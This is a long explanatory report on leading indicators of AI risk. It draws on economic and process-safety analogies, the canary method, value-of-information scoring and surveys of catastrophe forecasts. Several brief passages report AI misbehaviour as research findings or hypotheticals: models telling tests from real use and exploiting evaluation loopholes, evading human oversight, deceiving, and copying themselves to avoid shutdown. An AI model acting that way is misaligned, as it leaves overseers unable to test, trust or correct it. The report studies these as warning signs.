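# Leading indicators of AI risk: capability growth, safety research spending, governance and safety case quality

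## What is a leading indicator, and what would it warn of?

A leading indicator of AI risk is a quantity that people can measure now and expect to change before the level of harm from AI does. Economists use leading indicators to anticipate recessions, and safety engineers use them to find a worn-out part before it causes an explosion. The idea is newer in AI, and the worst harms have not happened, so nobody can look back and check which indicators predicted them.

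Leading indicators are appealing because a good one would give governments earlier evidence of AI risks. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

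### Which harms

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers people who use AI to commit fraud, launch cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market or to people's autonomy, come from wide adoption of AI.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

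The size of the harm matters as much as the kind, because an indicator that gives fair warning of an attack with 50 deaths may not help predict extinction. Certain laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, set a fairly low threshold for a "critical incident". The computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), drew on those laws when he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Forecasters usually ask about a far larger harm, such as a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, or extinction, by a date such as 2100. That long-run outcome is the "ultimate question", and a stated probability for it is a direct prediction. The safety report, quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*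 (2026), acknowledges that experts disagree about whether extinction is even plausible.

### Leading and lagging

The best-known economic example is the Leading Economic Index, published by The Conference Board, a business research group. It combines ten data series and, according to *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell Slightly in January* (2026), changes direction about seven months before the US economy does. One of the ten is building permits for new homes, which fall before construction does because builders need a permit before they hire a crew. The Conference Board also publishes a coincident index, which tracks the current state of the economy and includes payrolls and industrial production, and a lagging index, which changes direction after the economy does.

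*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote with the chemical industry, describes a chemical storage site that unloads flammable and toxic liquids from ships through flexible hoses, which wear out. The share of safety-critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule is a leading indicator, while the number of leaks from failed hoses is a lagging one.

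HSE wants managers to track both leading and lagging indicators, because each is a check on the other. If the leading figures are poor but nothing leaks, managers are probably measuring something too remote from what keeps the liquid in. For example, they may be tracking the percentage of staff who have finished induction training, when competence at one particular task matters more. If inspections run on time but the hoses still leak, the inspections are ineffective.

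The same check only partly works for AI. Analysts could compare a leading indicator with later losses from AI-assisted fraud, although Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on such misuse is limited. They could not do this for extinction, because there is no lagging series now and no one would survive to use a later one.

The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is also not always clear. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, calls it "rather more problematic" than the distinction between personal safety and process safety. For example, HSE counts a leak that hurts nobody as lagging because a control has already failed, yet the leak comes before the explosion that the control exists to prevent. For AI risk, the natural reference point is the harm itself, so deaths and losses are lagging indicators and anything that changes before them is a leading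 indicator.

### Forecasts, thresholds and causes

An indicator is a measurement, while a forecast is a judgement about what will happen. For example, last month's count of building permits is an indicator that someone might use to forecast a 30% chance of recession this year. People can agree on the measurement and still disagree about the forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

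A threshold is the value at which somebody has agreed to pay attention or act. The Conference Board's index signals a recession only when its six-month decline is steeper than 4.3% at an annual rate and weakness has spread to about half or more of its ten components. Its 1.3% fall in the six months to January 2026 was too small to meet the first condition. Both conditions last held in August 2025, but the Conference Board still expected the economy to grow by 2.0% in 2026, so that signal looks like a false alarm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one AI developer plans "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", meant to flag a dangerous capability that a model might reach before the next round of tests. Where to set a threshold depends on how much risk people will accept, and that cannot be settled by measurement.

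A leading indicator doesn't have to cause what follows it. Share prices, one of the ten components of the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index, tend to fall before recessions partly because investors expect economic trouble. Propping up share prices would not remove that trouble. Similarly, a rule that made AI companies publish more safety documents could improve an indicator without reducing the risk.

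### What a useful indicator needs

A leading indicator must first change early enough for somebody to respond. Seven months' warning is useful to a central bank. There may be less time in AI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

An indicator's definition also has to stay the same over time. In one survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two ideas sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. If the people who compile an indicator switch between such definitions, the series will jump even though nothing in the world has changed.

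An indicator also needs data that is regular and comparable from one reading to the next. HSE points out that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration. AI researchers have the further problem that their tests stop being useful. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, often saturate within two years of release. After that, the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

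For an indicator to work as a warning, people must know in advance which direction of change is bad. More leaks are clearly worse, but more money for AI safety research is harder to interpret. It could mean that the world is better protected or that the people closest to the technology have become more worried.

Finally, a useful indicator is hard to manipulate. HSE advises that the management team, rather than the person responsible for an activity, should decide how far performance may slip before it counts as a problem. With AI, the model being tested can also distort the result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

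An indicator can meet all five requirements and still have little relevance to catastrophe. Forecasting researchers measure relevance separately as the "value of information", which is how much, on average, learning the indicator's outcome would change a forecaster's belief about the ultimate question, such as whether a catastrophe will occur.

### Four families

Candidate indicators of AI risk fall into four main families.

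- **AI capabilities:** what the systems can do, for example how long a task an AI agent can finish without help. More capable systems can do more damage if someone misuses them or loses control of them.
- **Spending on safety research:** the money and people that go into making AI systems safe, often set against what goes into making them more powerful.
- **Laws and company safety policies:** the obligations that governments impose on developers, and those that developers accept for themselves.
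- **The quality of safety cases:** a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. How good these arguments are may be informative, but comparable data hardly exist.

Incidents and near misses make a useful fifth group for comparison, because they lie close to the harm itself.

Capabilities get most of the attention, including from developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company with the "alert threshold" only 50% for risk monitoring, on the ground that the company should monitor more than capabilities.

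A simple case for testing the five requirements is the number of companies with a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The count could plausibly give lead time, since companies write these policies before the dangers they describe arrive. The data are public, and anyone can repeat the count each year. The definition is less clear, because a two-page statement of principles and a detailed plan with named tests would count equally. Direction is a bigger problem, because the count might rise if companies have become more careful or if more of them are building dangerous systems. A company can also easily publish a document without changing what it does. The bare count is therefore a poor warning of catastrophe, and anyone who wants to use this family of indicators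 has to look at what the policies contain and whether companies follow them.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a systematic method for finding good indicators, instead of adopting whatever is easy to count. The method is named after the birds that miners once carried underground to warn them of bad air. It starts from an event that somebody already worries about and has three steps.

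Experts first name milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than what stands between today's systems and human-level AI, which is outside their expertise. They also advise asking psychologists which human abilities they find missing in machines. Overcoming each of these limitations then counts as a milestone.

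The experts then draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a node, and an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The exercise is partly meant to make the experts argue over where the arrows go, because this brings out assumptions that each would otherwise leave unstated.

The last step is to pick the canaries. A node qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, because it makes many other milestones possible, or if it is the only route to something important.

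One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two examples was the use of AI to manipulate voters. They suggested asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back, and supposed the answer was the clumsy language of automated social media accounts, which leads targets to break off the conversation. Language experts would then map the milestones towards more convincing bots, and one milestone, such as sentiment analysis (software that detects the emotion in a text), might be the canary.

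The other illustration concerned "high-level machine intelligence", AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. For this one, Cremer and Whittlestone had interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines about the limits of current methods. They drew the graph themselves and found three candidates: representations that separate a scene into abstract parts which a system can recombine, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as number or intention.

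They called the method a prototype and acknowledged its weaknesses. The graph is uncertain, especially when the event is vague. A wrong canary wastes attention, although they would rather accept some false alarms than miss a real one. A good map of milestones might even help researchers reach them sooner. The approach also assumes that some time passes between the canary and the event it warns of, and in some cases there may be almost none.

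Leading indicators are also hard to measure, as the second illustration shows. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that the first of their three canaries underpins mathematical reasoning, among other things. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is hard to say whether the canary came first, as the graph predicts, because Cremer and Whittlestone attached no test to it. Their method identifies what would be worth watching, but somebody still has to turn "flexible memory" into a number with a stable definition.

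### Who is asking for an early-warning system

Calls for such a system multiplied in 2026. One of the most detailed was the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), written by the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. It proposes a weekly council at which technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council would send a classified assessment to a single White House official with the power to order further tests or convene an emergency response.

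Others want international cooperation. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for a global agency that would support common standards for incident reporting and monitoring and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. In a speech on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, urged developers to open their laboratories to testing (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). She also proposed working with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety tests (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security*, 2026). The European Commission has already hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight, The Irish Times reported in March. They include METR, a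 Californian non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Most of these proposals cover who should meet and who should report to whom, but don't specify what to measure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do, using a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. They distinguish an indicator (a type of behaviour that would point towards loss of control) from an indication (a documented case of that behaviour). They list seven indicators, including deception and self-preservation, and propose a scale of warning levels that rises as cases spread from the laboratory into everyday use.

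Sarma and colleagues want several indicators tracked in real time, with triggers set in advance. For example, planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is far off once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of the research AI automates, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to disclose it because they fear competitors and regulators.

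## How do you measure how much an indicator tells you?

Suppose a government sets a trigger in advance, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, and an indicator then crosses it. How worried officials should be depends partly on how often the indicator would cross the trigger if no harm were coming, and partly on how likely the harm was before anyone checked the indicator.

### False alarms

If an outcome has a base rate of 2%, it follows in 20 of every 1,000 comparable situations. An alarm that sounds in 90% of the cases where the outcome is coming and 10% of the cases where it is not will sound in 18 of those 20 situations and in 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 15.5% chance of the outcome.

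People often expect a figure near 90% because they confuse the chance of an alarm given the outcome with the chance of the outcome given an alarm. The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of the outcome almost eightfold, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%.

The likelihood ratio measures the quality of the alarm as the probability that it sounds if the outcome is coming, divided by the probability that it sounds if the outcome is not. Here that is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, which become 9 to 49, or 15.5% again. An alarm with a ratio of 1 is useless because it sounds equally often either way.

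The same warning should raise a 20% estimate of the risk to 69%, but a 0.1% estimate only to 0.9%. Forecasters' starting estimates for AI do differ that much, so two of them can agree on how good a warning is and still disagree about how worried to be.

### Value of information

A likelihood ratio measures how much an event should change your estimate of the risk if it happens, but not how likely the event is. An event that would settle the matter is not much use as an indicator if it will almost certainly never happen. Value of information (VOI) takes both into account. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, applied VOI to AI forecasting questions.

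Call the ultimate question U and the indicator C. A forecaster gives P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), which is the probability of U if C happens. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate P(U|not C) from these, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely C and not C are, must average to P(U).

The next step is to measure the size of a change of mind. Forecasting researchers often grade a forecast by its log score, the logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever actually happened. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average improvement in that score from forecasting p instead of q, if p is right:

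KL(p‖q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. If C happens, the forecaster moves from P(U) to P(U|C) and expects to gain KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)). If C does not happen, the gain is KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U)). Weighting each gain by its probability gives the value of information:

VOI = P(C) · KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) · KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

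The result is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with the most that the forecaster could possibly learn, which is the answer to U itself. That maximum is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) · log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) · log(1 − P(U))

Entropy is highest when a forecaster's probability is 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing VOI by entropy gives the percent of maximum VOI, which is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the indicator should remove on average.

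Without this division, sceptics would seem to find nothing informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who puts the risk at one in a million. If his beliefs are consistent, he must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

Dividing by the forecaster's entropy also changes which updates count as large. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms alone do not produce that ranking, because the move from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large in percentage points and still about nine times as large in KL terms. The smaller move ranks higher only when each is measured as a share of the forecaster's entropy.

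### Two forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If AI does show this behaviour by then, she would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 28%. If it does not, she would have to lower it to 15.7%.

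Suppose the behaviour appears and 28% is the right forecast. In the 28% of cases that end in catastrophe, her new forecast scores log₂(0.28/0.20), or 0.485 bits, better than her old forecast of 20%. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) In the other 72%, it scores 0.152 bits worse. Her average gain is about 0.0265 bits. The same calculation for the fall to 15.7% gives 0.0089 bits. Weighted by 35% and 65%, the two gains come to a VOI of about 0.015 bits.

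The entropy of a 20% forecast is 0.722 bits, so Alice expects the indicator to remove about 2.1% of her uncertainty. (Rosenberg and colleagues report her VOI as 0.0045 because they use base-10 logarithms, but the percentage is the same in any base.) A 2.1% reduction is small but comparable with that of some of the better questions in their study.

McCaslin and colleagues surveyed superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions. One of them gave very different answers, putting the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. The indicator was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The forecaster gave that only a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened.

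| | Alice | The superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the indicator event | 35% | 0.5% |
| Chance of the outcome if the event happens | 28% | 10% |
| Chance of the outcome if it does not | 15.7% | 0.05% |
| VOI | 0.015 bits | 0.0029 bits |
| Maximum VOI | 0.722 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| Percent of maximum | 2.1% | 25% |

The superforecaster expects to learn only about a fifth as many bits as Alice, but the superforecaster's question is 12 times better when measured as a share of what there is to learn.

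The likelihood ratio explains the gap. Both forecasters' numbers imply that the indicator event would happen before the disaster in about half of the futures that end in one. But Alice also expects the event in 31.5% of the futures without a disaster, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The superforecaster expects it in fewer than 0.5% of those futures, which gives a ratio of about 111.

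However, the 25% is fragile because it depends on one person's guess about how they would react to something they consider almost impossible. If they had said 1% instead of 10%, the question would have scored about 0.9% of the maximum.

### Why near-certain events tell us little

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that at least one company will publish or update a safety framework next year. If one does, she learns almost nothing, because she already expected it when she estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe. There is only a 1% chance that no company does. Even if that would double her estimate to 40%, the question is worth only about 0.2% of the maximum. If it would make her certain of catastrophe, the question is still worth only 3.3%.

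Many proposed indicators of AI risk have this problem because they measure things that everyone expects to rise. News that AI systems improved again this year should not change many minds, but how fast they improved might. A good question therefore sets its threshold at a level that informed people are unsure will be reached. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their questions for this reason.

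### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person's beliefs. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know whether the indicator event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues again use KL to measure disagreement, adding up what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right.

In one of their examples, a worried person puts the chance of AI doom at 60% and is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive. A sceptic puts both chances at 1%. Both put the chance of doom at 60% if AGI arrives. If it does not, the worried person stays at 60% and the sceptic drops to 0.4%.

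Their disagreement starts at about 1.28 in base-10 units. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues weight these two outcomes using the geometric mean of the two people's odds that AGI will arrive, which gives a probability of 50%. The expected disagreement is then about 0.77 and the VOD about 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement.

An indicator's VOD and VOI can differ. In this example, AGI has no VOI for the worried person, who says 60% whether or not it arrives. It still has a high VOD, because its arrival would persuade the sceptic to agree with the worried person.

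The VOD also depends heavily on the compromise probability. By the sceptic's numbers, AGI will almost certainly not arrive, and the two will end up further apart. If the compromise probability also implies a wider gap, the VOD is negative, and Rosenberg and colleagues call the question a divergent crux.

### Expected updates are not predictive power

VOI and VOD measure how far people expect to change their minds, not whether the indicator predicts the outcome. For example, someone who firmly believes that comets bring famine could correctly calculate a high VOI for the next comet, even though comets don't predict famine.

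VOI also doesn't show which way an indicator points, since a question can score well whether it makes people more worried or less. Even if we know the direction of an update, we learn little about whether the event itself changes the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe if a given event happens, and they believe that most took into account everything else the event would reveal about the world. A forecaster might therefore become more worried if the United States passed strict AI laws, because governments tend to pass such laws when something has alarmed them. The same forecaster could think, without contradiction, that the laws themselves reduce the risk.

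People's conditional forecasts are also often inconsistent. McCaslin and colleagues had their survey software flag impossible combinations and ask people to revise them. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the same methods, treats inconsistencies as informative. It describes an expert who begins at 10%, thinks through one related event, and finds that the conditional forecasts imply 13%. On this view, if merely thinking about an event changes someone's forecast, the event must matter to them. That is a reasonable way to learn what an expert believes, but it makes the score even less like a measure of predictive power.

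The essay also rules out indicators whose definition overlaps with the outcome. For example, "extinction happens, and a newspaper predicted it" would score very well but give no advance warning, because it can't be confirmed until extinction happens.

### Testing indicators against past crises

Fields with many past disasters can test their indicators directly. One is the study of currency crises, in which a country's currency or foreign reserves suddenly collapse. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring a set of economic indicators, each with a threshold. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

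To score an indicator, they divide the share of quiet months in which it gave a signal by the share of pre-crisis months in which it did. This noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The imaginary alarm with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would score 0.11. An indicator that scores 1 or more is useless.

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the test to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The best monthly indicator was the real exchange rate, which compares price levels between countries. When the rate moved far from its trend, a currency crisis followed 62.1% of the time, 35.2 percentage points above the base rate. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.22, which equals a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

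You can't judge an indicator by its detection rate without also knowing its false-alarm rate. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signalled before 86% of currency crises, but it was just as likely to signal in quiet times, so its noise-to-signal ratio was 1.00.

Banking crises were harder to predict. The real exchange rate was again the best monthly indicator, but a banking crisis followed only 24% of its signals. Its ratio was somewhat worse, at 0.35, and the base rate was much lower, at about 10% instead of 27%. Reinhart and colleagues add that patterns are harder to find with fewer cases to learn from.

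These scores describe crises that the researchers already knew about. A harder test is how well the method would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis for someone using it beforehand. Berg and Pattillo ran this test in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), setting the thresholds using data only up to April 1995. They counted an alarm whenever the combined indicators implied more than a 25% chance of a crisis.

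The system raised 83 alarms, and 52 of them (63%) were false. A crisis followed the other 37%, compared with 24% of periods without an alarm. The system raised an alarm in only a quarter of the observations that preceded a crisis. These counts imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which is better than guessing. Berg and Pattillo found that the difference was statistically significant. Two rival methods they tested gave no useful forecasts.

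Raising the bar to a 50% chance cut the false alarms to one. It also left only five correct alarms for 122 pre-crisis observations.

Berg and Pattillo explain why indicators often look better in hindsight. With few crises and many candidate variables, some variables will fit the past by luck. Governments may also respond to a warning and prevent the crisis, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

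Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a detection rate. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated either. If the question is whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, nobody can call a signal seen today a false alarm until 2100.

Researchers can check sooner whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up with their forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. That would test whether the VOI figures reflect real changes of belief, although a forecaster could update exactly as predicted and still be wrong about the risk.

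## How good are direct predictions of AI risk?

Every VOI calculation starts from a direct prediction. Alice started at 20% and the superforecaster at 0.1%, and neither based their number on a measurement. A government could also rely on such predictions instead of the indicators, so it matters how people arrive at them and how often those people are right.

### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone and then in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to similar answers.

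The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Individual answers on extinction varied far more, from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding people who answered zero and the top and bottom 5% of the rest.

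The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its general question, it asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and a median answer of 5%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

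The median answer's apparent doubling in a year, from 5% to 10%, may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey replied, and staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that a question framed around extinction inflates estimates of the risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Portfolio cites a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their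 main concern in response to an open-ended question. Both results can be true, since someone may put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists gave the probability of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, in two scenarios. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI in 2030 can match or surpass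 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
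| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

LEAP's experts are less worried than the tournament's AI experts were, even if progress is rapid. But LEAP has different members from a wider range of fields, so this difference does not show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

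### How the question changes the answer

The last row of the table concerns a much smaller harm. Superforecasters gave it 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters were less worried than the experts about catastrophe, so calling a group optimistic about AI makes little sense without specifying the harm.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports higher estimates for a nearer date. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk and put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for each of 18 types. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable.

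If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap. As a rough comparison, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller harm would happen by 2031 if it happens at all, which comes to about 15% overall. Since $100 billion in damage is enough to count in both studies, either the Delphi categories overlap almost completely or the Delphi study's specialists in AI risk are much more worried than LEAP's broader panel.

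The time horizon matters just as much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, the groups behind *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For an event by 2100 that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the gap narrowed to 40% versus 30% when the question covered a thousand years and included a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

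Even careful survey designers can misreport what they asked. An early LEAP report gave 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030. Someone could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

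Statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure also appears in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the producers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative.

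### The track record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the tournament's short-range questions, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at four outcomes: scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

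These forecasters were not generally sceptical about technology. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individuals did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly better than the typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

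The institute then found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-run risk. The tournament therefore gives little reason to trust the superforecasters' 2.1% over the AI experts' 12%, or the reverse. The experts did better on AI questions, but that comparison rests on four outcomes, and someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

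Later forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

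Mathematics provides a sharper example. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this miss proves little by itself, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

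LEAP's two scenarios give a rough idea of how much this should raise an estimate of the risk. Using the panel's medians, someone who thinks slow progress is four times as likely as rapid progress, and ignores everything in between, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. If they swapped the weights, they would say 8.4%, and if they were certain of rapid progress, 10%. Underestimating the speed of AI progress could therefore make a risk estimate several times too low. But it could not explain the whole gap between these experts and someone who says 50%, who must also disagree with them about what happens once very capable AI exists.

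### Forecasters who changed their minds

Many forecasters have moved their dates earlier. AI Impacts asks by what year there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large an impact AI would have by 2040. On a scale with a maximum of 10, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Forecasters who can see that their estimates always move in the same direction should make a bigger change now instead of waiting to be surprised again.

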